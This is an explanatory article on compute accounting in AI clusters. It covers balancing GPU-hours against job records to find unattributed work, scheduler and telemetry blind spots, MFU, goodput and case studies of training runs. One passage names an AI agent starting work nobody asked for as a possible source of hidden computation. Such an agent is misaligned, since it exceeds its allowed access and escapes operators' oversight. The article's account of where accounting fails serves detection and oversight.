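# Detecting unattributed computation in AI clusters through workload accounting

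## What compute accounting measures

Compute accounting means matching the machine time available in a cluster of AI chips against the workloads that used it. Companies do it mainly to manage expensive hardware, but it is also useful for security and AI oversight. If a cluster did more work than its records show, someone may have run a program there without permission, possibly to train an AI model.

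AI clusters run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The most common are GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A node is a computer with one or more accelerators, and a cluster is a group of nodes networked so that they can work on one task together. People submit work to a cluster as jobs, which are requests to run a program on a stated number of accelerators. A scheduler, the software that shares out the machines, reserves accelerators for each job and records who asked for them and how long the job held them. This reservation is the job's allocation, and it counts in full even if the accelerators spend half the time waiting for data.

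A workload is computing done for an identifiable purpose, and it may take one job or several hundred. The two kinds that matter most here are training, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and inference, which runs a model without changing its weights, for instance to answer a customer's question. Attribution means linking machine time to a named workload and to a person or team responsible for it.

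A GPU-hour is a unit of time, equal to one GPU available, reserved or in use for one hour. Work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and people state the size of a training run in FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a chip common in large training runs, has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. An hour at that speed would give 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of the peak, a share called model FLOP utilisation (MFU), so one GPU-hour of training on an H100 may represent 0.7 to 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

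### The accounting identity

Every GPU in a cluster supplies 24 GPU-hours a day, and each of those hours belongs in one of four places:

installed GPU-hours = attributed + idle + out of service + unattributed

Attributed GPU-hours are those spent on jobs with a known purpose and owner. Idle hours are those when a GPU was functional but was running no job. Out-of-service hours are those lost to breakdowns, repairs and upgrades. Unattributed hours are the remainder.

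Take a cluster of 1,000 GPUs over one day, which gives 24,000 installed GPU-hours. Suppose that job records explain 20,400 of them, that GPUs stood idle for 1,700 and that 1,400 went to repairs:

24,000 = 20,400 + 1,700 + 1,400 + 500

The remaining 500 GPU-hours are unexplained. They make up 2.1% of the day's total, about as much as 21 GPUs running for 24 hours.

If the operator calculates idle time by subtraction, the 500 unattributed hours are counted as idle, and the day shows 2,200 idle hours and no gap. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, calculates idle time this way in its utilisation report. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for the report, defines idle time as whatever remains after allocated, planned and down time. A program that someone starts on a node without going through the scheduler would therefore count as idle time. To find it, the operator needs separate evidence that the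 chip was working. Telemetry, the hardware's own readings of power, temperature and memory use, can provide that evidence. In practice, then, an unattributed hour is one in which a GPU was busy and no job record accounts for it.

Honest errors can also create a gap or shrink one. SchedMD warns that nodes joining or leaving the cluster partway through a period distort the percentages. In *sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*, a thread on a Slurm mailing list, one user posted a report for July 2023 to August 2024 that puts recorded CPU time at 99.86%. Double counting shrinks the gap. When an administrator withdraws a GPU from service while a job still holds it and the rest of the node stays in use, Slurm counts the same hours as both allocated and down until the job ends. If that happened to 300 GPU-hours in the example, a true gap of 500 would appear as 200. A remainder of a few per cent is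 only a reason to investigate.

### Three ways to lose track of machine time

Machine time may have no job record, a record that assigns it to the wrong job, or a record that assigns it to an approved job that actually did something else.

The identity detects only time that has no job record. If the 20,400 attributed hours consist of 12,000 for training a language model and 8,400 for serving customers, and a clerk mistakenly records 300 of the training hours as customer service, the entries become 11,700 and 8,700, which still add up to 20,400. If the training team instead uses 1,000 of its 12,000 hours on an unapproved second model, the entries do not change. The gap stays at 500 hours in both cases, however many hours are involved.

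A balanced compute account is weak evidence that the cluster was used legitimately. An intruder with a stolen login can submit a job through the scheduler, which then records the hours with an owner and a false purpose. An employee with a real login can do this even more easily.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on any single workload, even one whose nature is unknown. For example, a job that held 2,000 GPU-hours cannot have included a training run that used 3,000. They call measuring this amount compute accounting. They distinguish it from workload classification, which identifies the kind of computing a job did, and from the finer check of which code or data it used. For large training and inference workloads, they thought cloud companies could probably measure the amount and identify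 the kind with data already widely available to them. They thought checking the code or data was not yet possible without looking at it directly. That check would often be needed to catch an approved job training the wrong model.

### Who keeps the records

How useful a gap in the accounts is as evidence depends on who recorded the other figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that standards for compute accounting did not yet exist. It wanted them so that organisations could manage their own computing budgets and AI could be overseen responsibly. Searches for hidden workloads have much the same two purposes.

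In one setting, a company checks its own cluster for computation run by intruders, by staff with private projects, or by an AI agent that has started work nobody asked for. The company knows how many GPUs it bought, holds the logs, and can send someone to inspect the machines. Its records may be incomplete, and an intruder may have tampered with them, but the company itself has no motive to falsify them. If 500 GPU-hours are unaccounted for, its staff can investigate the same day.

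In the other setting, an outside verifier checks a company or state that controls the records. That company or state supplies every number in the identity, including the count of installed GPUs. It can hide 500 GPU-hours by recording them as repairs or adding them to a declared training run, and the account will still balance. The account also omits any machines left off the inventory. A gap in such an account would more likely come from careless bookkeeping than from a secret project, because a competent cheat would have made the numbers balance.

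Erben and colleagues considered how the European Union could check what developers report about training. A regulator can demand two estimates of the same run, made by different methods, and compare them. But both rely on the developer's own figures, so the comparison cannot reliably expose fraud. Direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. Comparing reports also cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared.

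Renting machines from a cloud company partly solves this problem, because the cloud company, not the developer, produces the billing data. These data cover the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, and Heim and colleagues rate them as very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. Erben and colleagues add that this advantage shrinks when the developer and the cloud company have close ties or are the same firm.

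### Machine time and training totals

Compute accounting also has a legal sense, which is adding up all the FLOP, or all the money, that went into one model to see whether a law applies to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the EU's AI Act covers. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP and that it carries systemic risk above 10²⁵. Providers must keep records of how they estimated a model's compute.

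They can estimate it from the hardware or from the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues give a formula for each:

training FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × seconds of training × utilisation

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (fragment of text) a model reads in training, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (weight), and the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about four. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press article, repeats one example that estimates compute from parameters and tokens and another that estimates it from GPU-hours. In the first, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the lower EU threshold. In the second, a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s comes to 6.5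 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at a little under half their peak speed.

At that rate, the 500 unexplained GPU-hours amount to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A hidden project that used that many every day would take almost four months to reach the lower line and about 31 years to reach the upper one. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the same 2.1% would reach the upper line in under four months. These estimates assume that the project could use its hours together and as efficiently as an open training run, which would not be possible if they were scattered across distant nodes.

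Time accounts and training totals tolerate very different errors. Erben and colleagues report that the hardware and architecture estimates of a training total can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance may be adequate for a legal threshold that separates models of very different sizes, but it would not reveal a gap of 2.1%. The accounts also differ in scope. A time account covers everything one cluster did in a day, while a training total covers months of work on one model, possibly on several clusters, and leaves out whatever the law exempts.

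People disagree about what to leave out of a compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such totals, three of which have little to do with machine time. One is that laws should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer could stay under a single threshold by, for example, paying people to write data that a machine could generate. Another is that governments should update thresholds and standards regularly. A third is that developers may leave out the compute used to make free, openly available resources that already existed, although regulators may want to count resources that the same developer released only months earlier.

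The principle most relevant to time records is that developers should count all the compute they use upstream of the final system, including discarded branches of a run, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model from whose outputs the new model learns. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose much-quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that served as a teacher. A calculation based on the final model's parameters and tokens misses all such work. Job records can capture it if each job is labelled with the project it served. Erben and colleagues would count less. When a finished teacher model only supplies outputs, they include the inference that produced those outputs but not the teacher's own training.

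Casper and colleagues would also let developers exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for dangers to national security, if they can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. A time account has to include these hours even if a law exempts them. The GPUs were busy during that time, so leaving it out would create a false gap between the hours they were busy and the hours attributed to known work.

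The other two principles allow developers to use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as when they query another company's closed model, and require them to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check. For each activity, the report would describe the work and its purpose, justify any exemption or estimate, show the calculation and give the final cost and compute. This is close to an itemised version of the attributed column of a time account. However, Casper and colleagues do not ask developers to name the cluster or the dates, and without those details nobody could compare the report with a cluster's GPU-hours.

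## Job records on shared GPU clusters

On a cluster that uses Slurm, a job record starts when a researcher submits a script and requests, say, four GPUs for up to eight hours. The request may specify a GPU model or only the number of GPUs, as SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* explains. Slurm keeps the job in a queue until it can reserve four GPUs, then starts the script on the nodes that hold them. When the script finishes, fails or runs out of time, Slurm releases the GPUs.

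Suppose a researcher submits a four-GPU job at 21:10, and it starts at 22:00 and ends at 04:00. The job record will contain all three times, the user's name, the account charged for the job, the nodes and the number of GPUs. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that displays job records, lists more than 100 fields. The job uses 24 GPU-hours, because it holds four GPUs for six hours. The 50 minutes in the queue don't count, since the job held no GPUs then. In daily totals, 8 of the GPU-hours belong to the first day and 16 to the second.

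An account often covers a whole team, so it doesn't show which project used the hours. In *GPU Cost Allocation from CUR*, AWS Labs, which publishes software for Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers, describes how to tag Slurm jobs with a project or model version. The project name comes from a tag in the job's comment field, but the tag is only text and can be changed later with Slurm commands.

According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, Slurm tracks processors, memory and energy by default, but it tracks GPUs only if an administrator adds them to the list of tracked resources.

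Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers, which package a program with the software it needs. The unit that requests GPUs is a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. Each pod belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster that often corresponds to a team, and can carry labels such as "team: vision" or "project: translation". Kubernetes does not keep a permanent accounting database, so operators install a separate tool to store the history of pods.

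Kubecost's *Allocations Dashboard* describes how the tool assigns costs to teams, departments or products. Kubecost reads the labels on both the pod and the namespace, and uses the pod's label if the two differ. OpenCost, an open-source standard for the same task, divides a cluster's cost among workloads, idle capacity and overhead. It counts any capacity not allocated to a workload as idle, so its idle share, like Slurm's idle time, can include computation that ran outside any recorded workload.

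### The University of Chicago's data science cluster

The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute runs a shared GPU cluster for research and teaching, and publishes usage figures from its Slurm records. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Utilization* page had these year-to-date figures in late July 2026: 810,100 GPU-hours allocated, 77.7% of the available time and 73.5% of the installed time. Availability was 94.6%. From these numbers it is possible to work out the rest:

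| Use of installed time | GPU-hours (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated to jobs | 810,000 | 73.5% |
| Idle | 232,000 | 21.1% |
| Unavailable | 60,000 | 5.4% |
| Total | 1,102,000 | 100% |

The page is marked "Data freshness unknown", so the end date of the figures is uncertain, as is the number of GPUs. The institute's *Current Cluster Information* lists 140 GPUs as of September 2025, but a total of 1.1 million GPU-hours by late July would take about 220. The cluster has probably grown, because the institute describes its 2026 fleet as mostly H200s, and only 20 of the 140 GPUs were H200s in September 2025.

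The institute's *Methodology* explains both utilisation figures. Each night a program queries Slurm for the number of GPU-hours allocated, the number down and the total recorded. Dividing the allocated hours by the total gives utilisation of installed capacity. Dividing them by the total minus down and planned-down hours gives utilisation of available capacity, which is always at least as high. The institute publishes both because utilisation is, in its words, "the number most easily massaged". For some older days it has no Slurm breakdown to separate downtime from idle time, so it treats all installed GPUs as available and marks those days in the data.

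A sample record in the institute's *Open Data* shows how a day adds up:

3,360 reported = 1,843.5 allocated + 1,228.5 idle + 288 down

The record illustrates the format and includes an "Example Lab" among its users. Its hours add up because Slurm calculates idle time as the remainder, so any work done outside the scheduler would be among the 232,000 idle hours in the table. The institute has not yet installed the software that would measure what the GPUs were doing.

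The Chicago records also do not show which model of GPU a job used. A user can request an H100 and Slurm will provide one, but the institute's configuration tracks only GPUs in general, so the record keeps only the number of GPUs. The institute calls such hours "unattributed", meaning that the GPU model is missing, not the owner. SchedMD's solution is to list each model in the configuration alongside the general entry for GPUs. Even then, some records lacked the model although Slurm had allocated the GPUs correctly. A SchedMD engineer confirmed this in *GPU accounting for AllocTRES is missing GPU subtype for some jobs* (2020) and said he was working on a fix. If every GPU in a node is the same model, an administrator could also identify the model from the job's list of nodes, but the institute's nightly query does not collect that list.

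Without the GPU model, an hour on an A40 looks the same as an hour on an H200, although the H200 can do several times as much arithmetic, so nobody could convert the 810,100 GPU-hours into FLOP with any precision. The institute also has to treat all hours alike when it estimates their dollar value. On its *Value Delivered* page, it prices every hour at the average cloud rental rate for the GPUs then installed, which gives $2.7 million for the year to date. It thinks this is probably too low, because the newest GPUs are the most in demand.

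Outsiders cannot see the raw job records, which stay on the cluster. The institute names a research group only if an operator has approved it and at least three people in it used the cluster in the period. It lists other groups' hours under "Other". The institute never collects job names because they often contain grant numbers, subject identifiers or the titles of unpublished papers. A reader can therefore check that the totals add up, but not whether a particular block of hours had a legitimate owner.

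### Usage reports in SageMaker HyperPod

SageMaker HyperPod is Amazon's service for running AI clusters in its cloud. On HyperPod clusters that use Kubernetes, an administrator can give each team a quota, which is a guaranteed amount of computing. A team that needs more can borrow other teams' idle capacity. In March 2026, AWS extended borrowing to capacity not assigned to any team's quota, and administrators can limit this borrowing for each type of resource (*SageMaker HyperPod now supports idle resource sharing for dynamic cluster utilization*, 2026).

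AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* describes two reports. A summary report adds up each team's GPU-hours and separates quota use from borrowed use. A detailed report breaks the hours down by task, including tasks that the scheduler stopped early to make room for others. In AWS's example, 20 teams share a cluster and the administrator finds that Team A used 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its quota and 30 borrowed. The administrator bills the team for all 200. If finance staff dispute the bill, the administrator can export the detailed report and check the times, machine types and interrupted tasks.

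An investigator searching for hidden work who looked only at quotas could mistake the 30 borrowed hours for unauthorised use. Crediting those hours to both Team A and the team that left them idle would count them twice, which could hide up to 30 GPU-hours of unattributed work.

To produce the reports, the customer installs a program that monitors the cluster's pods and namespaces. AWS's *Generate reports* says that the program collects data continuously and that administrators can request a report at any time. AWS stresses that the reports include namespaces created outside the quota system, so a user cannot avoid being counted simply by making a new namespace. However, the program gets its information from Kubernetes, so it would probably miss a process started directly on a node, which is not a pod.

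Reports can cover one to 180 days. AWS Labs' *HyperPod Cluster Usage Report* lists a default data retention period of 180 days, which the customer can change during installation. A company that kept the default and first suspected a hidden training run seven months after it ended would no longer have the records.

### Innocent causes of unexplained hours

Missing labels are a common problem in reports by team or project. If a pod lacks the relevant label, Kubecost lists its cost as "unallocated". The owner may still be obvious from the pod's namespace and creator, and an administrator can use those details to assign the hours. The administrator can also configure the cluster to reject unlabelled jobs.

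A service account is a login that a program uses. When several people submit jobs through the same service account, the job records don't show who requested each one. For example, if an automatic testing system submitted jobs for 20 researchers, Slurm would record the testing system as the user every time. To find out who requested a job, the administrator would have to match it with the testing system's own log of requests, unless the job had a tag naming the researcher.

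Reorganising accounts can also make hours seem to disappear. SchedMD warns that when an administrator renames or moves an account, earlier usage stays under the old arrangement. A report on the account under the new arrangement may therefore show too few hours. Adding up its users' individual totals recovers the missing hours.

Sometimes a program keeps using a GPU after its job has ended. Slurm has closed the job's record and may list the GPU as free. An administrator can compare the program's owner and start time with those of the last job on that node, add the extra hours to that job and stop the program. Google Cloud documents a similar problem with storage. If a team deletes its claim on a disk but keeps the disk, the cost becomes unallocated.

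A job can also end while its record stays open. Jacobsen (2017), in *sacctmgr show runawayjobs not finding runawayjobs*, reported a case from Edison, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. After a crash, eight finished jobs had no end time, and Slurm kept adding hours to them. One had used 5,000 nodes, and Edison appeared to have delivered twice as much machine time in a day as was physically possible. When Jacobsen examined that job's record, its run time was listed as about 36 hours. Correcting the end time by hand reduced the run time to less than seven minutes.

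Slurm's check for such records had missed all eight because it covered only jobs marked as running or pending, and these were marked as completed. Jacobsen was thankful that one of the jobs was so large, since that made the error obvious. Three of the others had used only four nodes each, and an error that small could go unnoticed and hide a real gap in the account.

Correcting an open record can create another gap. In SchedMD's *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs*, the automatic repair sets the end time equal to the start time, so a job that used the machines shows no usage. An administrator can instead find out how long the job ran, for example from Slurm's emails about it, and enter the correct time by hand. In *Job cancelled into the future*, Andrus (2022) suggested looking for open records after another administrator noticed that one user's reported usage was the same every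 day, to a hundredth of a percent.

Records can also go missing when the accounting database is overloaded. A log in slurm-users' *sacct issue* (2019) showed a database discarding records of job steps, the parts into which Slurm divides a job. According to SchedMD, Slurm can keep a separate log of completed jobs, with the user, nodes, and start and end times. Comparing this log with the database can expose errors. In 2016 a Slurm user told SchedMD about several jobs for which the two disagreed. When a restarted job has several records under the same job number, *sacct* shows only the latest by default, so an administrator has to request the duplicates to count the hours from earlier attempts.

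Some legitimate work never goes through the scheduler. Engineers may test GPUs after a repair, or log in to a node directly to investigate a fault. Slurm counts time reserved for maintenance as planned downtime, even if tests keep the GPUs busy. The administrator can match this activity with maintenance tickets and login records, then enter it in the account as known work. If there is no ticket and nobody recognises the login, the hours need a security investigation.

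The remaining errors come from measuring time. Slurm's usage reports cover whole hours, rounding the start up and the end down, so a report requested for 09:10 to 17:50 covers only 10:00 to 17:00. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that leaves out 1,667 GPU-hours, more than three times the unexplained remainder in the earlier example. Using the same whole hours for every source removes this error. Totals also change when entries arrive late, so the Chicago institute recalculates the previous seven days every night.

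Comparing job records with telemetry adds further errors. If a node's clock runs five minutes fast, its GPUs will seem to start work five minutes after the job did and continue for five minutes after it ended. If the software reads each GPU once a minute, it can misplace up to a minute at each end of a job, which could come to 333 GPU-hours a day for 10,000 daily one-GPU jobs. Administrators can synchronise the clocks and allow a short margin around each job, but the margin will also hide very short unauthorised programs.

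Two totals may also differ because they measure different things. HPE, which sells software for managing AI training, warns in *Historical Cluster Usage Data* that the software's total may be lower than the cloud provider's because it leaves out idle time. The customer has to add the idle hours before comparing the two totals.

The published figures from these clusters do not show how large an innocent gap normally is. Chicago reports no unattributed share, and could not calculate one without measuring activity on its idle GPUs. In *By the Numbers*, the Ohio Supercomputer Center reports more than 3.1 million GPU-hours and 99.7% availability for fiscal year 2025, but neither figure measures how many hours lacked an owner. An operator would have to establish a normal level from its own records before it could tell whether a gap of 1% or 2% was unusual.

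### What a job record proves

A complete and accurate job record is strong evidence that a particular login reserved particular machines for a particular period, but it does not prove who was using the login or that the GPUs did any work. In the Chicago institute's records, a job that reserves eight H100s and uses one looks the same as a job that uses all eight.

Slurm's usage reports can make a team appear to have used GPUs on which it ran no jobs. Administrators can reserve machines in advance for a group of accounts, and Slurm's cluster report counts most of these reservations as allocated time. Reports by account divide the unused reserved hours equally among the accounts with access.

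Slurm can store more than the Chicago institute collects, including each job's GPU activity and memory use, if the operator has set up the software that gathers these readings. The readings do not appear in the usual cluster reports, so an administrator has to look at individual jobs to see them. Princeton University uses GPU activity readings in a tool that finds jobs with idle GPUs. In one example, a job had held four GPUs for nearly an hour without using any of them. The tool emailed the user a warning and would cancel the job if the GPUs stayed unused for two hours.

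An investigator needs evidence beyond the basic record to learn what a job computed. Slurm can save the script that a user submitted, if the administrator enables this. The script may start a program named train.py, but the program's code is in a separate file, which the user can change or delete after the job ends. The same script could train an approved model on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, and the two job records would differ only in their times and job numbers.

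## Utilisation and goodput in large training runs

Suppose a training job held 100,000 GPU-hours, made lasting progress in 92,000 of them, and ran at 40% MFU during that time. Its useful operations came to 0.92 × 0.40 = 36.8% of what the chips could have done at peak speed, but the job records still attribute all 100,000 GPU-hours to it. An investigator who expected the useful operations to match peak capacity over those hours would find 63.2% of the capacity missing, even though nobody had hidden any computation.

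Engineers use several metrics to explain that remainder, and they measure different things:

| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Time with any program running on the GPU | How much of the GPU the program used |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of the GPU with work assigned to it | Whether the work was computing or waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | Time the matrix-multiplying units were working | Whether the arithmetic served the declared model |
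| Memory activity | Time spent moving data to and from memory | Arithmetic on data already inside the chip |
| Power | Electricity drawn | Whether it went into arithmetic or moving data |
| MFU | Arithmetic the declared model required | Repeated and undeclared arithmetic |
| Goodput | Time or capacity that produced lasting progress | What the chips did in the remaining time |

### Readings from the chip

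The headline "GPU utilisation" percentage is the easiest measure to misread. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the cluster-management toolkit Omnia, defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program running on the GPU) was executing. Nvidia's A100 has 108 multiprocessors, the units that run kernels in parallel. A kernel running continuously on just one of them would show as 100% utilisation, even if the other 107 were idle.

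*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared utilisation, MFU and power in almost 3,000 short training runs on six GPU models. The Nvidia chips showed 40–55% utilisation but less than 1% MFU when they processed one text at a time. The only AMD chip showed 100% utilisation however many texts it processed at once, because its counter registers only whether the chip is active.

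Nvidia's *Profiling* describes finer counters. Multiprocessor activity includes work that is waiting for memory, so Nvidia treats a value of at least 80% as necessary but not sufficient for effective use. Tensor activity is the closest measure of the amount of training arithmetic. Because it is an average, 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip was fully active the whole time or that the whole chip was fully active for a fifth of the time. It also doesn't convert directly into FLOP. In Nvidia's demonstration on an A100, the tensor units were active about 93% of the time but delivered about 253 trillion operations per second, which is 81% of the advertised peak. Anyone converting the counter into FLOP should first calibrate it with a known load.

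The counters can also have gaps. Some of Nvidia's debugging tools need the same hardware, so engineers pause monitoring while using them, and the readings go blank for every GPU under that monitoring service. An investigator should treat a blank as missing evidence, because the GPU may have been busy.

Some dashboards combine the counters into one score. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a "real utilization" score with adjustable weights. The separate counters are better evidence than such a score because the same readings can produce different scores when the weights change.

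Power is hard to interpret without knowing how a job was set up. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% MFU and 307 watts at 28.1%, so a 70-fold rise in useful arithmetic raised power by only about 60%. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of GPU, numerical precision and batch size (the number of texts processed at once), MFU predicted power to within about 1%. With one line per GPU, the error was around 10%. They tested single GPUs, so their results leave out the power that large runs use for communication.

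### Model FLOP utilisation

MFU starts from the model and its recorded progress:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP per second of all the GPUs

For the training total of a whole run, the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens works well if a standard language model trains on short texts. It leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Enskat and Wiesner give a fuller formula:

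FLOP per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length

Heads are the parallel parts of the attention step, and sequence length is the number of tokens the model reads together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives the dimensions needed to apply this formula to the 405-billion-parameter version. Attention adds about 8% to the short approximation at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens and 134% at 131,072 tokens, where the approximation would miss more than half of the arithmetic. Software that skips unnecessary comparisons does less arithmetic than the formula suggests, but the approximation is still far too low for long sequences.

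Small models have a similar problem at ordinary sequence lengths. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports that attention took 26.5% of the FLOP in a language model with 130 million parameters and 15.2% in one with a billion.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should count only those. Reflection's Beam model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its 23.8 trillion training tokens therefore give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is 21 times as much. Automated tools can introduce this error. For example, the MFU tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the total parameter count when the active count is unavailable.

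Some training systems include a component whose weights stay fixed. It needs a forward pass but no updates, and engineers disagree about whether to count its computation towards model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *Innata-0* (2026) reports both figures for one run of a video model, 25.28% MFU without the fixed component and 31.04% with it.

The approximation is least useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and then trains on the results. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a tool for this kind of training, reports MFU only for the weight updates, which leaves out generating the attempts and the pass that scores them with a reference model. Reflection used 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning over four weeks, or up to about 7 million GPU-hours, and a total based on Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens includes none of that.

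MFU also depends on the peak speed in the denominator. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), H100s averaged 558 trillion operations per second. That is 56% of the advertised peak of 989 trillion, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that a large matrix multiplication can reach in practice. *LLMQ* (2025) found that an L40S reached about three quarters of its advertised peak in a large matrix multiplication, while a cheaper gaming GPU exceeded its advertised peak by 8%. MFU figures are comparable only if they use the same peak and include the same operations.

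### Goodput

Google measures the efficiency of its TPUs by how much lasting progress they produce. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, define "ML productivity goodput" as the product of three ratios:

goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the fraction of the fleet's chip-time capacity during which jobs had all their chips available at the same time. Runtime goodput is the fraction of that time spent on progress that was saved in a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. Program goodput is the time the arithmetic would have taken at peak speed, divided by the actual time.

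The job described at the start of this section had a runtime goodput of 92% and a program goodput of roughly 40%. If scheduling goodput across the fleet was 95%, the product of the three would be about 35%. Google reports scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size but does not publish absolute fleet-wide figures for runtime or program goodput.

If 1,000 GPUs train for two hours after their last checkpoint and then crash, that work is lost and the 2,000 GPU-hours do not count towards runtime goodput, even though the chips drew full power and did ordinary training arithmetic throughout. MaxText's *ML Goodput measurement*, the documentation for a Google library, classes this wasted progress as "badput", along with start-up, data loading and parts of checkpointing.

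Other teams define productive time differently. Meta's "effective training time" is useful training time divided by elapsed time. *LayerCheck* (2026) divides training time by the sum of training, checkpointing and recovery time, with no separate term for the job's first start-up. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a more detailed log that records the time whenever a job moves between phases such as scheduling, compilation, training and recovery. Work that a job repeats after a recovery does not count as productive. A log like this is more useful to an investigator than a single goodput percentage, because the investigator can compare it with the chip readings hour by hour.

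### Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, with a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, which is about one unexpected stop every three hours. Automation handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, but its counts add up to 268 of 419, or 64%. The error seems to be in the percentage for faulty GPUs, which the paper lists as 30.1% although its count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.

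Meta reports more than 90% effective training time. If that held during the 54 days, each interruption took up less than 17 minutes of training time on average. But 16,384 GPUs supply 21.2 million GPU-hours in that time, so stoppages and lost work could have used up to 2.1 million of them without leaving a gap in the job records.

Meta's MFU was 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384 and 38% when it trained on long sequences. Multiplying the 41% MFU by 90% goodput gives about 37%, almost the same as in the opening example. Training speed also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the GPUs ran more slowly in the midday heat. A 1–2% slowdown on 16,384 GPUs is equivalent to losing the output of roughly 160 to 330 of them.

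### Runs reported in 2025 and 2026

More recent reports show a wide range of normal efficiency. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) averaged 32.9% MFU in tests on 128 to 12,288 GPUs. The tests used mixture-of-experts models, which can lose time when too many tokens go to the same experts and the other GPUs have to wait.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports much lower figures for a model trained on up to 512 GPUs: 21% MFU in pretraining, 14% in training on long texts and about 8% in the next stage. The model's developers attribute the 8% partly to the way they processed and masked the data. MFU stayed well below 10% in post-training, which included fine-tuning.

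An auditor would probably question the GPU-hours reported for EngGPT2's long-text stage. The stage took about 2,000 GPU-hours over about 20 hours, on up to 512 GPUs, but running all 512 for 20 hours would have used 10,240 GPU-hours. Perhaps most of the GPUs joined only briefly, or one of the published numbers is wrong. An auditor with the job records could find out which in minutes.

*Apertus* (2025) shows how far a count of training GPU-hours can fall below the hours allocated. The main run of this open 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours, which implies an MFU of about 32% if each chip had the same peak as an H100. The developers warn that the 6 million hours exclude weight loading, failures, downtime and early performance problems. They estimate that a realistic run, including overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That comes to 8.8 million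 GPU-hours, so a count like theirs would miss nearly a third of the allocation.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), published by the operators of a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, gives a more detailed record of restarts across 224 training sessions over 73 days. In 12 cases, the software automatically kept retrying a failed job. It made 73 attempts in total and succeeded in four of the 12 cases. Each failed attempt could add hours to an allocation without advancing the training. Operators also excluded some nodes from the run, and three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions. An excluded node needs its own entry in the accounts, showing whether it was idle, under repair or doing other work.

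Dividing by cluster size gives about 25 sessions per 100,000 GPU-hours here, compared with about two unexpected interruptions per 100,000 for Llama 3. The two rates are not strictly comparable because sessions can also end for planned reasons, but they suggest that one operator's normal restart rate does not reliably predict another's.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

The 63.2% missing from the opening example can have entirely ordinary causes. The following breakdown assumes that the job ran on H100s, could reach at most the practical speed used in *Deep Ignorance*, and saved memory by full recomputation:

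| Use of peak capacity | Share |
|---|---|
| Useful training arithmetic | 36.8% |
| Restarts, start-up and lost work | 8.0% |
| Recomputation | 12.3% |
| Difference between advertised and achievable speed | 18.1% |
| Communication, memory waits and idle pipeline stages | 24.8% |

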